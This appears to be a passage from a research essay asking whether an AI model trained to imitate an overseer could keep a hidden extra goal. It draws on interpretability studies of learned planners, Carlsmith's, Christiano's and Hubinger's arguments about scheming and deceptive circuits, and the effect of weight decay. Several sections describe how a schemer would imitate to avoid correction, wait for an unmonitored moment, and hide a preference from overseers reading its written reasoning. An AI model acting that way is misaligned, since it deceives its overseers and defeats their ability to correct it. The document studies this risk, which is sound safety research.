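Researchers understand one learned planner in unusual detail. It belongs to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from rewards, not by copying a planner. It also runs its three layers three times per move, reusing the same weights, which a transformer can't do within one pass. For both reasons, it is better evidence of what training can produce than of what an imitator would learn.

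*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network's internal state predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used trained probes to read the plan square by square. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto a square, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network dropped a blocked route or planned to send a box to a different target.

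Bush and colleagues then altered these plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the internal signal for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the signal for the correct direction where the long route began. An edit counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. Across 200 levels of each type, edits to the player's route succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases and edits to a box's route in 56% to 81%, depending on which of the network's three layers the researchers edited. Random signals of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases for the player and 4% to 32% for the box.

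This intervention changed the plan but not the goal, which was still to get every box onto a target. The researchers supplied only the start of the long route, and the network computed the rest.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan without probes. The network stores it in channels, which are grids with one number per square. A high number in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The researchers edited these channels to make the network take a different action from the one it had chosen. Edits to the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and edits to a set of channels that hold only the next action worked in 99.7%. The researchers scored only the next action, so even the edits to the stored plan demonstrate control over just one step.

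The researchers' account of how the network builds its plans is more informative about reuse. Small patterns of weights extend a path from one square to the next. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a path and cancel it, and where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. This mechanism works wherever the targets are, so their locations are an input. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4.

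The preference for short routes works differently. Training penalised every step, yet the researchers found no stored value for path length. Paths grow only a few squares at a time, so the shorter one usually connects to the target first and the planner chooses it. If a delivery planner worked like this, "finish early" would be part of how it builds routes, with no separate representation for researchers to replace. To make the planner favour East, they would have to change how it chooses between routes.

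Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a mesa-optimizer because it plans internally and has learned values that guide the planning. Even if they are right, the network might be able to optimize for only one goal. A closer test of whether the planner can be reused would be to write a false target into the channels that track target locations and see whether a box ends up there. It would be harder still to get the network to plan for a goal that training never rewarded, such as leaving the boxes in a straight line.

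### Moving the destination in a maze

An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), edited something closer to a goal. Its network had learned from rewards to find a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner in training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Predictions based on three distances, including the distance from the fork in the path to the cheese, were right in 82.4% of mazes, while always guessing the cheese was right in 71.4%.

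So one network could head for either of two destinations and had a rough rule for choosing between them. An imitator with an extra goal also needs to do both, although here both destinations had been useful in training.

About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers set one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer, in one of these channels, to a high value, the network often went to the matching part of the maze. The edit changed the destination, and the network found the way there by itself.

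The edits only partly controlled where the network went. In small mazes without cheese, the moves leading directly to a chosen square had a typical probability of 0.647 each, or 0.695 when the researchers edited all eleven channels. At 0.647 per move, the network would follow a ten-move route exactly only about 1.3% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

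It's also unclear whether the edit changed the network's goal. The network may still have been heading for the cheese, but with wrong information about where it was. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the signal for cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. An imitator that favoured East because it mistook East for the fastest way would have a false belief, not an extra goal. Finally, the mazes have no loops, so only one path connects any two squares, and the network never had to compare routes.

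### Planning towards a different word

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, completes rhyming couplets. When they changed a target word, the model rebuilt its plan. They broke the model's internal activity down into *features*, patterns that each tend to represent one concept. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

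When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. The model changed the earlier words to fit. In one poem, a line about a peaceful night became one about a meadow when the target was "green", even though this broke the rhyme.

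The model therefore planned for the new target and chose the words in between without help. The change was small, like changing the van's last stop and having the imitator rearrange the stops before it. Ending a line with "green" is also hardly a new kind of goal for a language model. The result still supports the idea that a goal can refer to a concept the network already has, because the "green" feature is active wherever the word appears, even when it is misspelled.

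Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, possibly because their tools missed some. This kind of planning is less common in other models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word and shapes the words before it. They tested Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest model had features for "accountant" that made it write "an" instead of "a". When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

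Larger models don't always plan further ahead. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), steering Gemma-3-27B at the line break changed the next line's rhyme sound in 85% to 95% of cases at the most effective layers. The same intervention had no detectable effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Those models responded to changes at the last word of the first line, so they may look up the sound when they reach the rhyme instead of planning it ahead. Steering a model towards a particular word is harder than steering it towards a sound. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering towards "light" or "night" changed the word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B.

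Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tested two models with only one or two billion parameters. Injecting a rhyme word had no effect at the line break but worked at the last position before the model had to write that word, so the edit changed only the next step. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also found that Gemma-2-2B improvises on a poetry task where Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. On programming problems, Gemma switched between planning and improvising, even on similar tasks.

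### Goals that arrive in the prompt

Asking a language model for a different plan is much easier than editing its internal state. The same weights can produce a van route, a staff roster or a holiday itinerary, and the user's request sets the goal each time. Agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, depend on this ability. The delivery imitator would too, because the overseer states the plan's purpose in each question. This ability is the strongest evidence for the second premise.

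There is also some evidence that a language model represents a requested task separately from the word it applies to, so that either can be replaced. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they suppressed the features for "antonym" and put in features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave synonyms in all three languages. In separate experiments, they replaced "small" with "hot" and changed the output language. However, finding an antonym doesn't take planning, and the new features had to be about six times as strong as normal.

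In the same study, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was active in tasks as different as ordinary sums, a table of astronomical measurements and an academic citation. In the citation, the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

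The star graphs that Xu and colleagues used are a better example of planning, because the destination is an input to a multi-step computation. But every question sets the same type of goal, reaching a named point.

A model that accepts any request in words could still rely on separate habits for routes, rosters and itineraries, since its training data contain many examples of each. A researcher could test for this with unusual requests, such as a delivery order that alternates between odd and even house numbers and still finishes by five o'clock. If the model did nearly as well on many such requests as on ordinary ones, separate habits would be unlikely to explain its performance.

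An extra goal also differs from a requested one in that no prompt states it. The network itself would have to generate the signal that a request normally produces and send it to the same place. Injecting the word "green" showed that a planner can use a target that nothing in the poems called for. But the researchers supplied that signal, so the experiment doesn't show how a network would come to produce one.

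### When the planning is written out

Language models do much of their longer planning in text. On the star graphs, models solved much longer problems when they wrote out the steps than they could in a single pass. Without written steps, larger models could handle more branches, but not much longer ones. When the fine-tuned language models failed on longer branches, they usually gave a later point on the correct branch instead of the first one. A single pass might therefore be enough to find roughly where a long plan should go, but not its first step.

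In a model like this, the shared planner is the weights plus the text they produce. The model might be able to act on a preference that affects only the next delivery within a single forward pass. Reorganizing the whole week around the East depot would probably require written steps, and an overseer who read them might notice how often the depot came up. If the goal were dormant, the overseer would have nothing to notice until something activated it.

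How much the overseer could learn depends on how well the text matches the computation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and then asked how it got 95. It described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but it had actually used one pathway to estimate that the sum was around 92 and another to work out that it ended in 5.

But the model wrote that explanation after it had answered, and the sum was easy enough for a single pass. On a path of twenty steps, the model needs the earlier written steps to work out the later ones, so the text has to contain at least some of the real working. Xu and colleagues think their results support monitoring written reasoning, if similar limits hold for other kinds of problem. They trained their models to write out a particular method, so the experiment doesn't show how complete a model's written reasoning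 is without that training.

The steps a planner writes down could be accurate and still leave out a preference. Suppose the imitator writes its route one stop at a time, choosing each time among three stops that are about equally good. It could pick the one nearest East within a single pass and write down only the choice. Each step would look sensible, but after forty stops the route might have passed the depot several times. An overseer would have to compare many routes to notice the pattern. Such a goal needs little planning, so it could make use of the written planner without appearing in the text.

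### How far the second premise holds

For an imitator built on a capable language model, the second premise is probably true of the whole system, including its written reasoning. Such a model already accepts many kinds of goals, and the overseer's questions would keep training it to do so. The evidence for a single forward pass is much narrower. Networks can take a square in a maze, a point on a graph or the last word of a line as a target, and researchers can sometimes change that target by intervening inside the network. In each case, the new target was of a type the network already handled, so these interventions don't show that a network can make a competent long plan for a different type of goal.

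How easy it would be to add a preference for East therefore depends on what the overseer usually asks for. If many questions ask for routes that pass a certain place, the imitator needs a way to represent that request, and the preference could use the same representation. If every route question asks for the earliest finish, the route planner may have that aim built in, as the Sokoban network has its preference for short paths. Variety in the rosters and repair schedules would help only if the same planner handled them too.

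Researchers could settle much of this by training an imitator on the answers of a planner that pursues ten types of goal, leaving out an eleventh. They would then give the imitator the eleventh type of goal in two ways, by asking for it in a question and by injecting it internally, and compare the plans. If both methods produced good plans, an extra goal could use the existing planner. If only asking worked, the planner might still be reusable, but the goal would have to enter through the text or through an internal route that the researchers hadn't found. If neither worked, the imitator would have learned to plan for ten types of goal without learning a planner that an eleventh could share.

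## The computing cost of consulting an extra goal

Even if the imitator can store a preference for the East depot in a few thousand parameters, consulting that preference on every question takes computation that the imitator could have used to find a better route.

### What the imitator has to work out

Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning that a schemer needs into three tasks. In the delivery imitator, they would look like this:

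- It decides whether to imitate. Starting from its preference for East, it works out that matching the overseer now will protect the preference from correction, so that it can act on it later.
- It checks whether the moment to act differently has come. It needs evidence that nobody will correct this answer, and it has to consider whether the company planted that evidence as a test.
- It may also work for East in the meantime, for example by adding unnecessary stops there and inventing reasons for them.

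If the extra goal is unexercised, the imitator cannot make unnecessary stops, because those stops would change its answers. It still has to make the decision and the check.

Carlsmith thinks the decision to scheme is probably easy. The model only has to notice that avoiding modification serves its goal and that it can avoid modification by doing well in training. The people most worried about schemers tend to expect that checking for a good moment to act is easy too, at least for a sophisticated model. Carlsmith is less sure, especially if developers monitor the model closely and set traps for it. He compares it to choosing the right moment for a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep staging fake opportunities. A model that thinks too hard about its chances also has less capacity left for the questions it is given.

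The amount of computation the check takes depends on what the model is waiting for. Detecting an unusual customer code takes very little. Carlsmith mentions Paul Christiano's example, in which the signal is a factorization of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody knows how to factor. A model could verify it by multiplying the factors. But a signal this obvious might not appear until long after the model has helped people build better safeguards. A model that had to infer from ordinary correspondence that nobody would review this week's routes would need much more reasoning.

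### Skipping straight to "imitate"

Christiano's 2018 post *Open question* gives a reason to expect the most efficient imitator to do none of this. The post is about Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates without loops. Each gate runs once per input, so the number of gates measures the total computation. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that predicts well could be a "daemon", meaning an agent that predicts well only because doing so currently serves its own ends.

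His intuition was that it couldn't, because a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning about whether to predict well. He also argued that the agent must do some work to predict well, so the circuit for that work must already be inside the larger one. Suppose the delivery imitator were a circuit of a million gates and used 1,000 of them only to consult the preference for East. Removing those gates would leave a circuit of 999,000 gates that gives the same training answers.

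This assumes that someone could separate the 1,000 gates from the rest. But the parts of a computation can be tangled together in complex ways. Christiano listed this as a difficulty in proving the claim, second to the vagueness of concepts like "daemon". In the extreme case, the agent could be cryptographically obfuscated, and then no efficient procedure could take the circuit and return a smaller one that still solved the problem. One commenter replied that a proof only needs the smaller circuit to exist, not an efficient way to find it. That is a fair point about the theorem, but it doesn't help much with real training, because gradient descent also has limited time and could get stuck with a tangled imitator even though a smaller one exists.

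Eli, another commenter, questioned how much there would be to remove. Humans spread their genes while pursuing goals of their own, and a brain that aimed directly at spreading its genes might not be noticeably smaller, since encoding goals seems to account for so little of a brain's size. This is a good objection if the goal is dormant, because removing it saves only the reference and the rule, but removing a consulted goal also saves the reasoning about it.

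A further comment was that a small circuit for spreading genes might do better by aiming directly at proxies such as food and friends than by working out each time why they lead to more descendants. It would then keep pursuing them in a new environment where they no longer had that effect. Christiano agreed, and said his argument plausibly applied only to agents that do the task as a means to something else. His argument therefore counts against an imitator that matches the overseer for the sake of East, but not against one that learned "go through East" as a way to find fast routes with little computation.

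### When extra thinking time is free

One commenter on *Open question* answered that the smallest circuit could be a daemon. Suppose a circuit has to predict what a person will write down after thinking for *n* minutes, where *n* ranges from one to ten. It could chain ten one-minute simulations, then use a selector to output the result after minute *n*. A smaller circuit leaves out the selector and always outputs the result after minute ten.

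The smaller circuit still predicts correctly if, on every question that could come up in training, the simulated person decides not to change their answer after minute *n*. If each simulated minute takes a million gates and the selector takes 20,000, leaving out the selector makes the circuit about 0.2% smaller. But without the selector, when *n* is two, the simulated person has eight spare minutes to look for signs that the question can't be from training. If they find any, they can change the answer to suit themselves.

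Another commenter asked why the circuit wouldn't simulate just one minute. A circuit that did would fail on questions the person needs longer to answer. The chain has to be long enough for the hardest question, and stopping early on the easy ones takes extra gates. Removing only the part of the simulated person that looks for such signs may also be hard. If the person is a neural network, that part still affects the result on training questions, though its contribution looks like noise.

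The example shows that the most economical predictor can have spare computing time, but it doesn't explain where an extra goal would come from. Its circuit includes a person with a hidden plan because the task was to predict such a person. An imitator of an overseer with no interest in East would have no such plan to copy.

Transformers have the same feature, because they normally run all their layers on every input, even easy ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that models didn't use more of their depth on harder problems or on questions with more steps. On questions that required combining two facts, the second half of the layers showed no sign of computation that helped the prediction. When Xu and colleagues gave their small transformer more layers, it still didn't learn to plan further ahead on star graphs. If an imitator also has spare late layers, it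 could use them to consult its preference for East without taking computation away from planning the route.

### A small circuit that learns

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that selecting for small circuits might not prevent deception, even if the circuit has no computing time to spare. He accepted that a deceptive model is slower than an honest one because it has to keep checking whether it is still in training. But some tasks require learning on the spot, such as classifying a picture using labelled examples supplied with it. If a circuit has to handle many such tasks, the most efficient design may be to run a learning algorithm that finds a suitable model for each task, and then use that model.

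The inner model then need not be fast, because the fastest way to search for a model doesn't necessarily find the fastest one. The search might select for simplicity instead, and the simplest model that solves a hard task could be an agent with a goal of its own. Hubinger called this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee", because selection for speed applies to the circuit that runs the search but not to the model it finds.

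Hubinger also gave a formal argument that merges a set of tasks into one large task. It proves that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, there is also a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. A commenter noticed that the proof would work for any property in place of deception, and that it never uses the assumption that the circuit searches for a model. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it, and said he had included the learning story to make its premise plausible. His conclusion therefore depends on whether the smallest circuit would learn on the spot.

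Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher now at Google DeepMind, doubted that it would. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write the program directly, he argued, but a directly written program would be faster. A requirement to be as fast as possible should therefore remove the learning for the same reason that it removes the deceptive reasoning. In the extreme, the program could store every answer in a lookup table.

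Hubinger replied that a circuit's size includes its width, so a giant table would need far too many gates. Even if only speed mattered, he said, some sets of problems are too large for a table. For example, it is hard to imagine a faster way to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function than something like gradient descent. Shah conceded that the smallest circuit and the fastest program are different, and that a table wouldn't work for an infinite set of problems. He still expected the fastest solution to combine very good heuristics that solve the problem directly.

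The delivery imitator can't use a table, because a town with 10,000 addresses has about $10^{112}$ possible lists of forty. But the roads stay the same, so it doesn't have to relearn the town for each list, and Shah's heuristics seem more likely than on-the-spot learning. Hubinger's argument is stronger for an imitator that also has to plan for unfamiliar companies from a description of their past decisions. Even then, a network can learn from examples in its prompt by a direct calculation, as the small transformers trained on linear regression did. Such a calculation has little room for an agent with its own goals.

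### Ten steps out of 10,000

Carlsmith made a rough estimate of how much the decision to imitate would cost. He imagined a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, meaning steps that have to happen one after another. If the decision takes at least ten steps, and the model starts on the task only afterwards, the decision uses at least

$$\frac{10}{10{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

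of the serial computation. The most that a schemer could save by having a simpler goal was a million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001%. The first percentage is 1,000 times as large as the second, so Carlsmith guessed that the extra reasoning matters more than the simpler goal.

The two percentages measure different resources, and nobody knows how training would trade one for the other. This hardly matters for an extra goal like East, which is added to the overseer's goal and saves no parameters, so consulting it uses more of both resources.

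*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) partly checks Carlsmith's figure of 10,000 serial steps. It calculates upper bounds on the longest chain of elementary operations in one forward pass. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Carlsmith's figure is therefore about right if each step is an elementary operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. But ten such operations aren't enough to reason about training. If each step of reasoning takes a whole layer, his network has only 1,000 steps, and ten of them are 1% of the total.

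Other assumptions change the result by several orders of magnitude:

| How the imitator consults East | Share of serial steps | Relative to 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps out of 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 times |
| Ten steps out of 1,000 | 1% | 10,000 times |
| 1,000 steps out of 10,000, for a careful check | 10% | 100,000 times |
| In parallel with the route, with one step of 10,000 to combine them | 0.01% | 100 times |
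| Conclusion cached, with one step of 10,000 to read it | 0.01% | 100 times |

Working in parallel still uses some of the network's width. If the reasoning takes up 1% of the width for ten steps out of 10,000, it uses 0.001% of the total computation. Parallel work also isn't always possible. To judge whether a detour through East would be noticed, the imitator may need to compute the overseer's route first, in which case the two steps have to run in sequence.

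Caching works well for the decision to imitate, because the answer is the same every time. The weights can encode "match the overseer". Carlsmith notes that this takes up parameters, just as a goal does. He adds that gradient descent might fix the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. If the preference for East survived, it would be a dormant goal rather than a consulted one, because it would no longer be the reason for imitating. The check is harder to cache because its result depends on the question.

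A model whose memory lasts between questions could do the reasoning once and look up the result later. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if people can't interpret such a memory, there is no fixed limit on how much hidden serial computation went into its contents.

Some newer designs also have many more serial steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studied a model that writes by repeatedly revising a whole passage. If people can't interpret what passes from one revision to the next, the upper bound is 608,016 serial operations over 48 revisions, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. Ten operations would be 0.0016% of the larger number. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the actual percentage would be about three times as high.

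Counting elementary operations may still understate how hard it is to consult the extra goal. The best language models that Xu and colleagues tested could follow at most seven or eight planning steps in a single pass, even though they perform thousands of elementary operations. If the imitator had to trace two planning steps to decide about East before starting on the route, it would use a quarter of an eight-step limit. Carlsmith himself thinks the extra reasoning could easily take too little computation to matter next to other influences on training.

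### Why a second planning call needs its own layers

How much the imitator can save by sharing its planner depends on when it uses the planner. A transformer processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and applies the same layers at every token position. If the planner is in layers 20 to 40, those layers could plan the overseer's route at one position and a route through East at another. The second plan would need no new planner parameters.

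Using the planner twice in sequence within one pass requires a second planner, because information only moves up through the layers. A plan that is ready at layer 40 can't go back to layer 20. Suppose the imitator first finds the overseer's route, then plans the best detour through East to see if it is worth making. The detour has to be planned by the second planner, in layers 41 to 60. If a planner takes a billion parameters, as in the invented example, the extra goal then adds a billion parameters instead of about 10,000.

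Nobody has measured how much computation a planner needs to consult an extra goal, but there is evidence from a simpler task. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a model has to look up Bob's mother and then her boss. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) trained small transformers on such questions about fictional people. Each person had 17 relations to other people, chosen at random so that the models had to memorize them.

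With 1,000 people, each relation takes about 10 bits to record, since it picks out one person in 1,000. Earlier work had found that transformers can store about 2 bits per parameter. Leaving aside the few other facts in the data, this gives three possibilities:

| How the model answers | Bits to store | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| One set of facts, used twice | 170,000 | 85,000 |
| A separate set of facts for each lookup | 340,000 | 170,000 |
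| Every two-step answer memorized separately | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

The number of facts learned by models of different sizes best fitted the second possibility. The models seemed to learn each fact twice, once for the first lookup and once for the second. When they wrote out the intermediate answer, they seemed to need to learn each fact only once. Tests on held-out questions supported this, because a model answering directly couldn't use a fact in a two-step question if the fact had appeared in training only as a single-step question. However, probes didn't find the intermediate answer inside the models, so the evidence for two lookups is indirect.

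Other studies have traced the two lookups more directly. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that language models answer the first part of such a question in their lower layers and the second part in their middle and upper layers, where they can use only the knowledge stored there. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), changing the first intermediate answer had the most effect in the first layer, while changing later ones had an effect in higher layers. A survey, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), concludes that a question with *k* such steps usually needs at least *k* rounds of attention, and cites evidence that widening a network doesn't make up for too few layers.

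An imitator that needs a second planner also has to learn it. Training adjusts each set of layers separately, so what the first planner learns about road closures doesn't automatically reach the second. If the second planner only works on East and never changes an answer, imitation gives it no feedback. It could be competent only if the imitator also used it for ordinary questions, for example to improve a first draft of a route. Even having the right information in the right layers may not be enough. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a model that was forced to store the first of two facts in earlier layers than the second and still failed to combine them.

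Planning for East at an earlier token position only partly avoids the problem. Later positions can use the result without repeating the work, but only in layers above the one where it first appeared. A conclusion reached at layer 40 is therefore available only from layer 41 onwards, however many tokens ago the imitator reached it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that in a standard transformer, only the written tokens carry results from later layers back to earlier ones. The imitator could write down its plan for East and start again at layer 1, but the overseer might read the plan.

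Looped transformers are an exception, because they run the same layers several times before producing each token. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), looping works like a deeper network whose blocks of layers share weights. An imitator with this design could call one planner twice without storing it twice, though each call would still take time. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that looped models can use facts from single-step questions in the second lookup of a two-step question, which standard transformers do poorly.

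But having the same weights available doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to reuse them. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that an ordinary looped transformer was far from perfect at combining facts, especially facts that had never appeared in two-step training questions. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models to predict every token, as language models normally do. Both standard and looped transformers got almost no questions right when the intermediate answer had never appeared in a two-step training example. The researchers then built a looped model that passes the intermediate answer to the second loop as a token. Two of its three versions were nearly perfect when trained to predict only the final answer. When trained to predict every token, the new design improved at first and then got worse.

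A dormant goal mostly avoids the limit on reuse. When the unusual customer code appears, East can replace the overseer's goal as the planner's input, so the planner runs only once. An imitator with a consulted goal could save almost as much computation by running a simple test first and planning for East only if the test succeeded. Its extra work on training questions would then be little more than looking for a signal, much like that of an imitator with a dormant goal.

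## What training does to a goal that never changes the outputs

Suppose the imitator already has its preference for East, perhaps left over from earlier training. Whether the preference survives a long run of imitation depends on what happens to the weights that store it. The imitation loss can change them directly, and weight decay can shrink them. Training can also put the same capacity to other uses, and updates that improve imitation can change the weights as a side effect.

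### Where the imitation loss has no effect

Gradient descent changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the loss. For a dormant goal, the imitator's output on a question $x$ has the form

$$f(x) + s(x)\,h(x),$$

where $f$ is the ordinary answer, $h$ is the change that favouring East would make, and $s$ is the switch that lets it through. On every training question $s(x)$ is zero. Changing $h$ then makes no difference to the output, so the loss gives its weights a gradient of exactly zero. The switch's own weights also get no gradient if a small change would still leave it fully off.

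If the switch is only almost off, with $s(x)$ at one in a million, for example, East still has a tiny influence on the answer, and training can slowly reduce that influence. Strictly speaking, the goal is then exercised even if the order of stops never changes, because the loss depends on the probability that the imitator gives to the overseer's order. If East's influence lowers that probability from 99% to 98%, the loss on that question doubles, from 0.010 to 0.020.

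When the imitator consults a goal, it reaches its answers by reasoning that ends in "match the overseer". Damaging that reasoning would damage the answers, so the loss maintains the weights that carry it out. But if the imitator's preference drifted from the East depot to the West depot, it would still conclude that it should match the overseer. The loss gradient can therefore keep the imitator consulting some goal without keeping that goal fixed on East.

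### How fast weight decay works

Weight decay multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each training step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. A weight that gets no gradient has nothing to offset this, so after $T$ steps

$$w_T = w_0(1-\eta\lambda)^T.$$

With $\eta = 3 \times 10^{-4}$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $T = 100{,}000$, about 5% of the weight remains. It halves roughly every 23,000 steps.

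The planner and the concept of the depot shrink too, but the imitator needs them for ordinary questions, so the loss pushes them back up as soon as shrinking makes its answers worse. Decay therefore keeps shrinking only the parts needed just for the extra goal, which are the reference to East and the rule for when to act on it.

A preference that once justified a ten-minute detour justifies only a 30-second one at 5% of its original strength. If the signal passes through three such weights in a row, each at 5%, it justifies a detour of less than a tenth of a second. The rescaling that transformers do between layers doesn't restore the part about East, because it rescales all the internal activity at a given position together.

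Language models provide a natural test of the formula. Each token has a row of numbers, its *embedding*, which represents it in the input. If a token never appears in the training text, its input row gets no gradient, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) pointed out that weight decay should then shrink the row towards zero. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked this in OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model with public training data. They found 251 rows that were almost zero, and none of those tokens occurred in a 364-million-token sample of the training data. All but one of these rows had shrunk to between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths, very close to what the formula predicts for that training run. Tokens that did occur in the sample had rows of ordinary size, between 0.11 and 0.60.

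The same study also shows how sharing protects weights. Some models use one table of embeddings both to read tokens and to predict them. Prediction gives every row a gradient at every step, because the model has to learn which tokens not to predict. Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 published models for near-zero rows belonging to tokens that could occur in an input. They found such rows in 67 of the 190 models with separate tables and in none of the 101 models with a shared table.

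The outcome depends heavily on the training run. The learning rate usually changes during training, so what matters is the sum of $\eta\lambda$ over all the steps:

| Training run | Sum of $\eta\lambda$ | Share of an unused weight that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps at $\eta = 3 \times 10^{-4}$, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 3 | 5% |
| 10,000 steps at the same settings | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1,000 steps of fine-tuning at $\eta = 10^{-5}$, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.001 | 99.9% |
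| OLMoE's pretraining | About 26 | A few trillionths |
| Any run without weight decay | 0 | 100% |

If each round of distillation were a short fine-tuning run like the one in the third row, twenty rounds would still leave 98% of the preference. Developers can also exempt some weights from decay, as the OLMo 2 team did with embeddings.

A goal used very rarely may not last much longer than one that is never used. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) compared language models trained with a weight decay $\lambda$ of 0.1 and 1.0. The stronger decay made predictions of rare tokens worse but hardly changed the average training loss, so developers who watched only that average wouldn't have noticed.

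### What decay means for the two views

The loss preserves only the parts of the extra goal that the imitator also uses for imitation. The view that extra goals are easy to add relies on the planner being one of those parts. In the invented example, the billion-parameter planner is shared, but the 10,050 parameters of the reference and the rule are not, so the loss does not preserve them. After 100,000 steps, the imitator might still plan superbly but have almost no tendency left to plan for East.

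The reference could avoid decay if the overseer sometimes asks for routes through East. The imitator then needs a way to represent that request, and the extra goal can use the same representation. Decay would then shrink only the rule and any other weights that connect the preference to the planner's input.

On the opposing view, the imitator has no planner, so an extra goal needs its own. Training doesn't use any of that planner's weights, so weight decay shrinks them all. Because a planner works through many steps in sequence, losing most of the strength at each step would ruin it long before the weights reached zero. Weight decay is a problem for an extra goal on both views, but an imitator that already has a planner would have much less to relearn if it lost the goal and something later restored it.

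### When two circuits give the same answer

The formula for unused weights doesn't apply to a consulted goal, because its weights are in use. The problem with a consulted goal is instead that there might be a more direct route to the same answers. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied what weight decay does in such cases.

They wanted to explain *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. Their networks were one-layer transformers that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Memorizing and applying the rule both produce perfect answers on the training examples, so training accuracy can't explain why the network switches from one to the other.

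Varma and colleagues explain this by efficiency. A *logit* is the score a network gives a possible answer, and a larger logit for the right answer lowers the loss. A circuit, meaning a mechanism inside the network, is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. When two circuits both give the right answer, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the efficient one and letting the other shrink. Memorizing needs larger weights with each added training example, but the rule needs no larger weights for 10,000 examples than for 5,000, so with enough examples the rule is more efficient.

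This predicts that a network will go back to memorizing if its training set becomes small enough. The researchers trained networks on all the examples until the networks made no errors, then continued training them on a subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other examples fell sharply to almost zero. They named this *ungrokking*. How far accuracy fell depended only on the size of the subset, not on the strength of the weight decay.

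If the delivery imitator has one circuit that matches the overseer directly and another that reasons about East first, training should strengthen the direct one, even if the imitator has plenty of spare computing time. Ungrokking also suggests that an ability can disappear when training stops requiring it, even if no example contradicts it.

But the direct circuit has to exist before training can strengthen it. In a simplified model of two competing circuits, Varma and colleagues found that the less efficient one could either disappear or survive in a weaker form, depending on how the size of the weights affects the output. The circuits in that model are also separate, and their outputs add together. A consulted goal might share most of its machinery with ordinary planning, and then training would not be choosing between two distinct circuits.

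The researchers note that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, though more slowly, so something else must also favour the efficient circuit. They suspect that gradient descent itself does. They also expect large language models to contain many circuits that each contribute something different, rather than two that compete sharply.

### Capacity and slack
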